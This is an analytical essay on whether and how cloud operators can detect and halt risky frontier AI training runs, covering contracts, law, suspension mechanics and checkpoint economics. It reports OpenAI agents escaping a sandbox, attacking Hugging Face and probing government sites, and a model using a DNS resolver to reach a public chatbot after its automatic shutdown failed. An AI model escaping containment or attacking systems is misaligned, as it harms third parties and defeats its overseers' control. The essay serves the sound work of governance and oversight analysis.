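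Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. By then the recordings were probably no longer on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first story, and its sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

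Before August, anyone at Microsoft who looked at the account's billing records could see an enormous amount of storage in the Netherlands. But storage can hold anything, so the amount became evidence only after journalists supplied an explanation that Microsoft could check against it. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

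Some people at Microsoft may have been able to guess what Unit 8200 was storing. The Guardian described a meeting in late 2021 at which the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed moving large amounts of sensitive intelligence material to Azure. Microsoft replied that Nadella attended only briefly and that nobody discussed what the material was. Its engineers later worked with the unit on security. One source thought it was fairly obvious what was going on when a spy agency kept asking for more room for audio files. The Guardian also reported that executives worried that some staff in Israel had not told the first review everything they knew. If so, some employees had information that had not reached the people who could act on it.

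An operator hosting a training run has similar records and could use them in the same way. If a whistleblower claimed that a developer had secretly trained a model at a certain site in June, the bills and power data could support or refute the claim without anyone reading the code. They would be much less useful for checking a claim that the developer had skipped its safety tests. Microsoft also had an easier moral question once it had the facts, because its terms already prohibited the practice, whereas a risky training run may not break any of the operator's terms.

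### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke out of a sandbox, a test environment walled off from the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that hundreds of them took part in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down, then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

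Outsiders learned of this pause only after it had ended. Kahn dates it to late July, but OpenAI announced it on 18 August and gave Astra's possible hacking ability as a second reason for it. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold then, while staff trained smaller models to check the safeguards. OpenAI had also introduced new monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the monitor flagged a probable breach of a critical security boundary and staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they were to pause the activity.

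The next failure came on 20 September. A model was learning to search for information, and OpenAI had routed its web traffic to a stored copy of the internet. The model could still reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

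OpenAI then extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. In its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admits that its safety case had relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The public heard of the pause on 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI planned to replace the run in which the model had escaped with a new one that included more alignment work, which is training to make the model behave as its developer intends.

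By November OpenAI had described its defences more fully. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, begins with containing models in sandboxes during research, then covers their use by staff and the public. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds. The output also stops if the system itself goes down. Reinforcement learning depends on a model's output, so halting the output should stop the learning too. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the halt, and in September most of the delay came after the alert.

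Little has been published about what the host knew. In its August post, OpenAI says that alerts go to its own safety, security and research teams, and does not mention a cloud operator. The rest has to be inferred from what operators normally measure. CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, advertises software that monitors a cluster for hardware errors and for changes in the time that chips take to exchange results. When the software detects a fault, it moves work off the affected machines so that the job can continue. CoreWeave says that an unnamed large AI lab trains frontier-scale models with this software.

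A host with such tools would probably have noticed a big job stopping. It could not have told from the machines whether the customer had stopped the job for safety, because of a bug, or to make room for something else. If OpenAI had filled the machines with other work, the host might have seen no drop in activity. The escape would have been harder to notice, because messages to a chatbot are a tiny amount of data compared with the traffic inside a training cluster. If the host ran the DNS resolver, it may have had a log of the messages, but somebody would have needed a reason to search it. Software that looks for broken hardware would have found nothing wrong, because the hardware was working properly.

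Sometimes the developer was also slow to find out, or at least to tell anyone. According to TechSpot, one of OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics site in June, and the authorities there heard about it only in September. Outsiders made some of the discoveries. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

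In October, after newspapers had reported all this, an executive at any firm that rented machines to OpenAI could know that this customer had twice lost control of models during training or testing, and that an automatic shutdown had failed the second time. Knowing this would not let the executive predict the next run with certainty, but it is much more specific than knowing that AI can be dangerous, and the operator could learn it without reading any of the customer's code.

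### Public warnings and the duty to ask

No operator can plausibly claim to be unaware of the general risk, because its customers acknowledge it publicly. In the prospectus for its share offering, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also warned that models could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline because they are getting better at concealing their aims. It added that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

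Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a warning there is weak evidence that a disaster is likely. But Anthropic's warnings match what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says elsewhere. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that companies do not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems.

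The developers disagree about how far the warnings apply to their own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman described "various degrees of misalignment" in OpenAI's unreleased models, while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. President Trump believes the fears are overblown, according to Condon. An operator may agree with him, but it would then have considered the warnings and rejected them, so it could not claim ignorance and would have to defend its reasons.

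General knowledge of this kind may be enough to create a duty to inquire, even though the operator can't tell from it which run is dangerous. The operator knows that frontier training carries a serious risk and, from its records, that it is probably hosting such training. Asking about precautions is a small burden compared with the harm that better precautions might avert. The argument is that an operator in this position may not carry on without asking. We expect the same of a landlord who knows that a tenant makes fireworks at home, even if fireworks are legal and most such tenants never start a fire.

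Suppose, for illustration, that a run has one chance in 10,000 of leading to a disaster that kills a million people, and that an inquiry has one chance in ten of finding the weakness and getting it fixed. The inquiry then saves ten lives on average. If it costs $5 million, that is $500,000 a life, far less than rich countries routinely spend to save a life through road safety. This result is much more sensitive to the one-in-ten chance than to the cost. If the developer's own researchers cannot tell whether the model is safe, a questionnaire from the cloud operator may find nothing, and the expected benefit falls towards zero however large the disaster would be.

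That is a reason to ask about things an outsider can check. An operator is badly placed to judge whether a model is hiding its aims, but it could check whether the customer's halt system covers the rented cluster, whether anyone has tried it there, and whether the customer will report an escape within a day. On 20 September, a test of the automatic shutdown might well have been more useful than another opinion about the model.

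Critics can reply that this argument applies to many companies besides cloud operators. Chip designers, memory makers and power companies see the same news about AI. TechSpot reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thinks AI labs that cannot control their systems should shut down, so the most important chip designer can hardly claim ignorance either. If general knowledge creates a duty to inquire, that duty seems to bind all suppliers equally, including the firm that sells the cooling pipes. Developers would have to answer the same questions from hundreds of suppliers, and the duty would give no reason to single out the cloud operator.

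I think the reply is right about the source of the duty but overstates how equally it applies to everyone. A supplier needs to know roughly what its product is for before it can ask about that use. A memory maker that ships parts to a chip company may not know which developer will use them, or for which run. The operator knows the customer, the site and the dates. Upstream firms that deal directly with a developer are in a similar position, at least when they sign the contract. Broadcom, for example, backs debt on racks of chips for Anthropic and could easily ask. So the duty to inquire extends part of the way up the supply chain, and the suppliers could reasonably share one inquiry instead of each conducting its own.

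### What American law counts as knowing

Courts have had to decide how much a supplier must know before it shares liability for a customer's wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and the family argued that they had done too little to remove it. A federal statute allows victims to sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

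The Court asked whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack so as to help it succeed. It reasoned that knowledge and assistance can partly make up for each other, so someone who gives very substantial help may be liable with less knowledge. The companies had little of either. They had treated the group like their billions of other users, and nothing connected their services closely to this attack.

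A cloud operator that provides a dedicated cluster differs from a social network in almost every respect the Court mentioned. It negotiates with the customer, builds or adapts a site for them and works with them for months. The Court also left room for liability where a firm provides routine services in an unusual way, or sells especially dangerous goods. It cited a 1943 case in which a drug company had posted morphine to a country doctor in quantities so far beyond any normal medical need that the amount alone suggested the doctor was supplying it illegally.

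An order for 100,000 accelerators is unusually large, but a lawful frontier developer would place the same order, so its size is not evidence of anything illegal. A claim that the operator aided and abetted the developer would probably fail, because aiding and abetting requires the person who receives the help to commit a wrong that a court recognises, and training a large model is generally legal.

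*Taamneh* still stands, and later decisions have made it harder to base liability on general knowledge. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court applied the same approach to gun makers that allegedly knew some dealers were selling to traffickers, and found that this did not amount to aiding and abetting the illegal sales. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a copyright case, it held that an internet provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are pirating music. The provider must have intended its service to be used for piracy. An operator that knows only that some frontier models may be dangerous is therefore far from legally liable for any of them.

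Export law requires less. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, published a policy statement about advanced chips used to train AI models. It warns that a firm may need a licence to supply such chips to a cloud company if it knows the company will use them to train a model intended for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a customer based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to a foreign cloud company that already has the chips and learns of such a purpose, and to Americans who support the training.

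The relevant knowledge here is what the model is for, which an operator's meters cannot show. But the export regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness when a firm consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them, so a cloud company cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask what a model is for.

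The statement explains how existing rules apply and creates no new ones, so a cloud firm would still be subject to those rules if the department withdrew the statement. The rules cover only a few purposes and a few countries. They do not apply to a model that an American developer trains carelessly in Texas, however dangerous it may be.

The export rules also ordinarily let a seller take a customer's word for what it intends to do, but require the seller to investigate once it meets a "red flag", a suspicious circumstance such as an order that does not fit the customer's business. If operators applied the same test to safety, general warnings about AI would not oblige them to question every customer, but a publicly reported escape from a customer's own sandbox would surely oblige them to question that customer. By that standard, OpenAI's hosts should have been asking questions from July 2026.

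## What happens when an operator stops a run, and how soon it can restart elsewhere

If a developer gives an operator bad answers about its safeguards, the operator's mildest option is to refuse it new capacity, which lets the current run continue. Anthropic orders its computing power at least a year ahead, so a refusal today would mostly affect models it has not begun to train.

The operator can also take back only some of the machines, and the run can often continue on the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical manual, describes software that drops failed machines from a run and divides their work among the others so the run can continue. If an operator withdrew a fifth of the accelerators from a run with 40 days left, the run would need about 50 days.

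An operator can suspend a customer's account from its own control software, without entering the data centre. This cuts the customer off from some or all of the machines it rents. Suspension may work less well when the customer runs its own software directly on the hardware, because the machines could keep running after the account closes.

In that case the operator can isolate the network. Blocking the cluster's connection to the outside world would have closed the route by which OpenAI's model reached a public chatbot in September, but the accelerators could still have exchanged results, so some kinds of training could have continued. Blocking the connections between the accelerators stops the training, because none of them can start the next step without the others' results. In the manual's example, the program times out after 60 seconds.

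As a last resort, an operator can cut the power. This works on any machine, whatever software it runs, and may be the only option for a landlord who provides the building but not the computers. It also stops everything else on the same supply, and a sudden drop of several hundred megawatts in demand can disturb the local grid. Confidential computing doesn't prevent any of these measures, because an operator can switch off a machine without being able to read its memory.

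### Stopping a customer and stopping a model

Heim and colleagues want operators to enforce AI rules, for example by refusing to run an unlicensed model or by disabling one that spreads like a computer worm. But an operator's controls act on accounts, machines and cables, and a model may not match any of these exactly.

If a developer devotes a whole cluster to one run, the operator can stop that run by switching off the cluster. Developers also run several jobs on a cluster at once, or move a job between groups of machines. The operator may see from its telemetry that 20,000 accelerators are training something, but someone would have to look at the customer's code or files to find out which model it is.

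The developer doesn't have this problem. OpenAI's halt system, for instance, tracks its research jobs individually. An operator worried about one model would therefore do better to ask the developer to stop it, and to keep suspension as a threat in case the developer refuses. That threat is less credible if carrying it out would also shut down a service that millions of people use.

### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

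Suspending a cloud account can disrupt much else, as a case in May 2026 shows. Railway hosts other companies' applications on Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud and its own machines. On 19 May, an automated process at Google Cloud suspended Railway's account by mistake, along with many others, without warning the customers. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's timeline of what followed.

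Railway's monitoring raised the first alarm at 22:10 UTC, and a minute later users could not log in. By 22:19 its engineers had found that Google had suspended Railway's account. (The report gives 22:20 as the time of the suspension, which can't be right if the engineers already knew about it.) Google restored access to the account at 22:29, 19 minutes after the first alarm.

The outage nevertheless lasted about eight hours. Railway had its account back, but its machines were still off and it could not reach its disks. The first disk returned at 23:09 and the last at 23:54. The network resumed carrying users' traffic at 01:38, and Railway's main services were working by about 04:00. Railway then had to bring customers' applications back gradually, because starting thousands of waiting jobs at once could have overwhelmed the system.

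The damage also spread to machines that Google did not control. Railway's network kept temporary lists of where each application was running, and it could refresh them only from a server on Google Cloud. When the lists began to expire at 22:35, applications on Amazon's cloud and on Railway's own hardware became unreachable, although they were still running. At the worst point, nobody could reach any application that Railway hosted, in any region. Most of the people affected were Railway's customers and their users, who had no dealings with Google.

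InfoQ (2026) noted that Google had not publicly explained why it suspended the account. Railway is redesigning its systems so that losing any one cloud no longer takes down the rest.

A suspension takes effect in minutes, but undoing it can take hours because the disks, machines and network have to come back in the right order. This applies to AI developers as well as to Railway, which was hosting websites and databases, though an operator would presumably take more care with a customer with a contract worth billions. A developer that runs its training and its public service from the same account could lose both in a suspension.

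In Anthropic's case, that would affect many businesses. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 of revenue over the previous year. An operator can limit the harm by suspending only the machines that do the training, much as Microsoft disabled only some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions. It has to know which machines those are, so better telemetry lets it stop a run more precisely.

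### What a run loses when it stops

Large training runs often stop unexpectedly. *MoFa* (2025) notes that Meta's training run for the largest version of Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Developers therefore save checkpoints regularly. A checkpoint holds the model's weights, the running averages that the program uses to calculate how far to adjust them, the program's position in the training data and a few other settings. With all of these, a run can continue almost as if it had never stopped.

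The work done since the last checkpoint is lost. A stop can come just after a save, when almost nothing is lost, or just before the next one, when the loss is a full interval. On average it is half an interval:

average loss = number of accelerators × checkpoint interval ÷ 2

If a run on 100,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every hour, a stop loses half an hour of work on average, or 50,000 accelerator-hours. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the lost work would cost $150,000, compared with $7.2 million a day to rent the cluster.

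Measured losses come close to the formula's prediction. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 runs that had stopped abnormally on a cluster of 504 accelerators. At the stage of training the paper used for comparison, the cluster saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.1 hours, and the actual average was 0.98 hours. Some of the cluster's operators had deliberately stopped runs just after a save, which lost only a few minutes of work, while unexpected failures could lose two or three hours.

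Developers can also save checkpoints more often. The manual recommends saving one every five to ten minutes for a run on 512 accelerators. At ten-minute intervals, the average loss on the 100,000-accelerator cluster would fall to about 8,300 accelerator-hours. If the operator gives even an hour's notice, the developer can save a checkpoint before the run stops and lose almost no work.

Restarting also takes time. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that the accelerators have to reconnect to one another before they can load the checkpoint, and that this step alone can take 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) on 2,048 accelerators. It takes longer on larger clusters. Even so, a developer that gets the same machines back should be training again within hours.

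### Who holds the checkpoints

All this assumes that the developer can still reach its checkpoints. The manual recommends saving them first to fast disks inside the machines and then copying them to cloud storage. Both may belong to the operator that suspended the account. Railway could not reach its disks for at least 40 minutes after Google had restored its access, and a developer whose account stayed suspended might not be able to reach its checkpoints at all. Whether the operator may withhold them depends on the contract.

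A developer can protect itself by keeping copies of its checkpoints with another company. At 14 bytes per parameter, which is typical of a common way of training, the checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is 14 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits a second can move that in about 20 minutes. A daily copy to a second cloud costs very little compared with the run. A developer that expected trouble with its operator would surely make one, so an operator can't count on holding the only copy.

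A checkpoint from late in a run is also a working model, and stopping the run doesn't remove the abilities it has already acquired. If an operator stops a 90-day run on day 80, the developer may already have most of what it wanted, and it can use the latest checkpoint as it is or train it further on far fewer machines.

Stopping a run can pause, delay or prevent the training. A pause ends when the run resumes on the same machines. In a delay, the run moves elsewhere and finishes later than planned. Prevention means the run never finishes, perhaps because no other operator will take it or because the developer gives up. One operator can pause or delay training by itself, but it usually needs other operators to refuse the run too if it wants to prevent the training, unless it holds the only checkpoints.

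A delay can still be useful. OpenAI needed 11 days in September and October to block its models' access to the internet and resume training. If an operator can delay a run by several weeks, the developer has time to repair a safeguard and a regulator has time to investigate.

### How long a move takes

The delay depends on how long the developer needs to switch operators, how much of the run is left and how much capacity it can find. Let *s* be the number of days it takes to switch, *R* the days of training left on the old cluster, and *f* the new cluster's speed as a share of the old one's. The remaining work takes R/f days on the new cluster, so the run finishes s + R/f days after the stop. Without the stop it would have finished after R days. The delay is the difference:

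delay = s + R(1/f − 1)

Suppose the switch takes 14 days, the run has 40 days left and the developer can find only half its former capacity. The remaining work then takes 80 days instead of 40, so the run finishes 14 + 40 = 54 days late. These numbers are illustrative, since no frontier developer has published an account of a forced move in the middle of a run.

With the same 14-day switch and 40 days of training left, the delay changes as follows:

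| Share of the old capacity found (f) | Delay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 days |
| 80% | 24 days |
| 50% | 54 days |
| 25% | 134 days |

When replacement machines are scarce, the shortage matters much more than the time it takes to switch. The delay also depends on how much of the run is left. With five days left instead of 40, finding only half the capacity would cause a delay of 19 days. With 40 days left, a replacement cluster that was 50% faster, perhaps because it had newer chips, could make up nearly all of the 14 days the developer had lost.

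The delay changes most if the developer loses its checkpoints. Suppose the 40 days were the end of a 90-day run and the only copies are on the old operator's disks. The developer then has to repeat all 90 days of work at half speed, which takes 180 days. Adding the 14-day switch and subtracting the original 40 days gives a delay of 154 days, nearly three times as long as in the first example. With a delay that long, the developer might well prefer to abandon the model and start a better one.

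The formula assumes that *f* stays the same for the rest of the run. A real developer would keep looking for machines and add them as it found them, so the true delay would probably be shorter. The formula also leaves out the other work that suffers if the developer takes machines from its users or research.

### Which operators Anthropic and OpenAI use

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading independent developers, each buy from several cloud operators at once. This is evidence for the view that the operator is the most replaceable link in the supply chain.

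Anthropic's figures come from the filings for its share offering. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum Anthropic must spend with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the figure for SpaceX, which is a maximum because either side can end those agreements early. OpenAI has made no such filing. Its figures are less certain because they come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), which is based on filings by OpenAI's suppliers and on company announcements.

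| Developer | Operator | Contracted amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About $138 billion |
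| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together |

The Amazon figure for OpenAI is what remains of the $248 billion that AIStockWire counts for the two developers after subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion.

Both developers are adding smaller suppliers. Anthropic has deals with Nscale and Lambda (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). OpenAI will get 457 megawatts of capacity over six years from TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD chips, according to Dina (2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Anthropic Direct also lets Anthropic do without some of what a conventional cloud operator provides.

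Developers have no comparable choice further up the supply chain, where ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Over several years, then, cloud operators do look like the easiest link to replace.

But a developer that has just lost its cluster can't restart the run on machines it has only contracted for in the future. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. AIStockWire notes that about half of the total, $451.2 billion, is for leases that had not started by that date.

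Some of the promised capacity may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the commitments either depend on conditions, such as the supplier getting finance or permits, or come with a right to terminate. Part of the Lambda deal, worth $34.9 billion, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes also distinguishes capacity a developer has under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running.

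### Why a large run is hard to move

Operators have few idle machines. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors the market for computing power is "intensely competitive" and that its main suppliers, which also compete with it, might put their own needs first. Even the largest operators run short. Sean reports that in late October Microsoft told investors some of the accelerators it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned.

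Still, a rich developer can find machines at short notice. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its total spending on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic paid significantly more for this than for comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The effect of the shortage is largely to raise the price, which might not deter a developer with a nearly finished model.

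Some of the available machines don't suit a training run. SpaceX's Colossus 1, which Anthropic leased in May, has roughly 150,000 H100 accelerators, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that in training, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at every step. Citing the bank Mirae Asset Securities, it puts the cluster's utilisation under its previous user, xAI, at 11%, compared with 40% or more at Google and Meta. Anthropic planned to use the site mainly for inference, which doesn't require all the chips to work in step.

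If the 11% figure is right, and if all the chips count as H100s, the site did as much work as about 24,000 H100s running at full speed. A uniform cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation does the work of 40,000. A developer that moved its run from the uniform cluster to Colossus 1 would have more than twice as many chips but an *f* of only about 0.6. The mixture of chips probably doesn't fully explain this, because H100s and H200s calculate at the same speed, and a developer could train on the 150,000 H100s alone. Poor software may have contributed, and another developer might have done better.

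A run is also harder to restart on a different type of chip. A developer writes its training program for a particular family of accelerators and divides the model among them according to how much memory each has and how they are connected. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use different software from Nvidia's GPUs. The developer can move the numbers in a checkpoint from one family to another, but its engineers may have to rewrite the most speed-critical parts of the program, divide the model differently and check that it still learns as before. A small difference in how two chips round their results could destabilize a run that has been stable for weeks.

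Anthropic has prepared for this better than most. Forlini reports that its software for spreading work across different chips and clouds took years of significant investment to build. A developer without such software could not build it in the 14 days of the example. Anthropic's software assigns each job to a place to run, but that doesn't mean a half-finished run can switch chips overnight.

PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency migration off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, software changes and slower service. The estimate dates from the second quarter, before Anthropic had signed the last of its SpaceX contracts, so the figure would probably be higher now. The estimate covers a whole site that serves users, and moving one training run should cost much less.

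For the very largest runs, the developer also has to find a big enough site. On 20 November 2026, Oracle said its Abilene campus, where OpenAI trained a model it calls Astra-6, was nearly complete. Oracle's next campus of that size, Shackelford, had its permits but was still waiting for its Nvidia racks (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). If OpenAI had lost a run that filled Abilene that week, Oracle could not have moved it to Shackelford. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle is about as large, but Amazon built it for Anthropic and filled it with Trainium chips. OpenAI could have spread the run over several smaller sites, but the run would have been slower and required more engineering work.

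Most runs are much smaller than that. A month on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have been enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. At $3 an hour per accelerator, such a cluster costs about $660 million a quarter, and Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It could in principle replace the cluster by diverting about 7% of its computing from other work. Its customers might get slower answers and its researchers would have to postpone some experiments, but it would not need a contract with a new supplier.

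A developer of this size can therefore best replace an operator with the others it already uses, where it has accounts, software and perhaps copies of its checkpoints. A start-up that rents everything from one cloud would find it much harder to restart, even though its run is smaller. A developer's ability to restart depends on how large the run is compared with the rest of its machines, and on whether enough of those machines are the right type and in one place.

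### Weeks and years

Replaceability also depends on how long the developer can wait. In the first few hours after a stop, it can do almost nothing except check its copies. Within a few weeks, it can move a medium-sized run to machines it already rents. Over a few months, it can buy more at a high price, if it finds a seller. New capacity ordered at the time of the stop should start to arrive after 12 to 18 months. Over several years, the developer can change suppliers altogether or set up its own sites.

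Firms further up the supply chain are extremely hard to replace over ten years, but a training run that is already under way barely depends on them. If ASML stopped selling its machines tomorrow, current runs would continue unaffected. Chip factories would keep using the machines they have, and developers wouldn't run short of chips for a long time. If Nvidia refused new orders, its existing chips would still work, though a long run might eventually need spares.

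In the middle of a large run, the operator is harder to replace than the chip maker because the run depends on it every minute. The same is true of the electricity supplier and of a landlord who can shut off the power. Whether an operator is less responsible now because the developer can replace it later is a moral question. In practice, its ability to delay a run is greatest near the start, when the most training remains, and shrinks with every checkpoint the developer copies to another cloud.

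## When an operator may cut a customer off, and what it costs

An operator that can switch off a cluster within minutes may have no right to do so, and even if it has the right, using it may cost billions of dollars. A contract can't physically prevent a suspension. It can only make the operator liable for damages if it cuts off a customer without good grounds. An operator that cites its contract as a reason for not acting can therefore point to the cost of breaking it and the importance of keeping promises, but can't claim that it was unable to act.

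### Standard terms

Large operators have an acceptable-use policy, a list of things customers may not do with the rented machines. Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, the policy applies as soon as a customer creates an account. Amazon's policy prohibits illegal activity, encouraging violence, breaking into other computers and sending spam, and Google's has similar prohibitions. These rules mostly concern what customers do to other people, and a developer that lawfully trains a risky model on its own cluster does not obviously break any of them.

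Operators have wider rights to suspend an account. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer breaches the agreement or if the customer's use "poses a security risk" to Amazon's services or to anyone else. Google's standard terms usually give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy, but Google may suspend the account immediately if it reasonably believes the customer could harm the service or its other users.

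Under terms like Amazon's, a host could probably have suspended OpenAI in July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, because an attack on another company is plainly a security risk to others. The September escape is a harder case, because questions to a public chatbot do not directly threaten anyone's security.

Amazon and Google can also end their standard agreements for any reason on 30 days' notice, without having to prove that a customer did something wrong. Giving notice is a poor way to stop a current run, but it is more useful for refusing the next one. A developer with less than a month of training left could finish, and any other developer would have time to copy its checkpoints and look for new machines.

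The last usual term is the payment commitment. In a "take-or-pay" contract, the customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity over several years whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue this way, and Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its cloud commitments, which total at least $475 billion, regardless of use. A developer that pauses its own run must keep paying, but the payments may stop if the operator suspends the service. An operator worried about a run therefore has a financial reason, as well as a technical one, to ask the developer to stop it rather than suspend the service itself.

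### OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave

The biggest customers negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is public because CoreWeave filed a partly redacted copy with the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It forbids CoreWeave to suspend OpenAI's service "at any time for any reason", with a few exceptions.

CoreWeave may suspend the service to obey a court order or a binding demand from a regulator. It may also suspend it at OpenAI's request, for maintenance that both companies have agreed to, or when an event beyond its control, such as a natural disaster, prevents it from providing the service. The suspension clause also refers to the payment terms, presumably to cover unpaid bills. It does not mention danger to the public or breaches of the acceptable-use policy.

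Even when a court orders a suspension, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately unless the law forbids it, help challenge the order if OpenAI wants to, and restore the service as soon as it can. OpenAI generally does not pay while the service is suspended. Under Amazon's standard agreement, by contrast, the customer remains responsible for any charges that build up during a suspension.

OpenAI still has to follow CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy. If it breaks the policy and somebody sues CoreWeave as a result, OpenAI may have to cover the cost, without the cap that applies to most other claims under the contract. This protects CoreWeave's finances but doesn't stop the misuse. A serious enough breach might justify ending the contract, which would normally take much longer than a suspension.

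The contract also restricts what CoreWeave may find out. CoreWeave has no right to assess the data OpenAI puts on the machines, and may collect only the statistics it needs to provide the service, such as errors, security events and capacity use. Those statistics must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's confidential information. Even if CoreWeave already held all the readings a workload classifier needs, it might breach the contract by using them to work out which stage of training OpenAI had reached.

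OpenAI must report a security incident within 72 hours, but only if it affects CoreWeave's services, systems or confidential information. An escape like the one in September might affect none of these. An operator that wants to hear about such escapes would need an extra clause. CoreWeave must keep what it learns about OpenAI by observation confidential unless the law requires disclosure, so it could hardly warn other operators on its own initiative.

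If CoreWeave cut OpenAI off anyway, the damages could be very large. The contract caps each company's liability to the other and rules out claims for lost revenue, but neither protection covers wilful misconduct. OpenAI would surely argue that a deliberate shutdown in breach of the contract was wilful.

CoreWeave keeps more discretion with some other customers. It can suspend customers of ARENA, a service for trying out its machines, "in its sole and exclusive discretion". Another contract that CoreWeave has filed lets it end an order on 30 days' notice if someone claims that the service infringes a patent or copyright. OpenAI's contract gives CoreWeave two other ways to respond to such a claim, but does not let it end the order in this way. OpenAI evidently had more bargaining power. In the deal that CoreWeave (2025) announced that March, OpenAI also received $350 million of CoreWeave's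 shares.

CoreWeave also knows that it is hosting frontier training. When it expanded the arrangement in September, CoreWeave (2025) announced that the new capacity would power the training of OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models. It has promised not to interrupt that training unless somebody with legal authority tells it to.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has claimed a much broader right over Anthropic. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced it would take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Musk then wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by what they did to make their model, Claude, good for humanity. He added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

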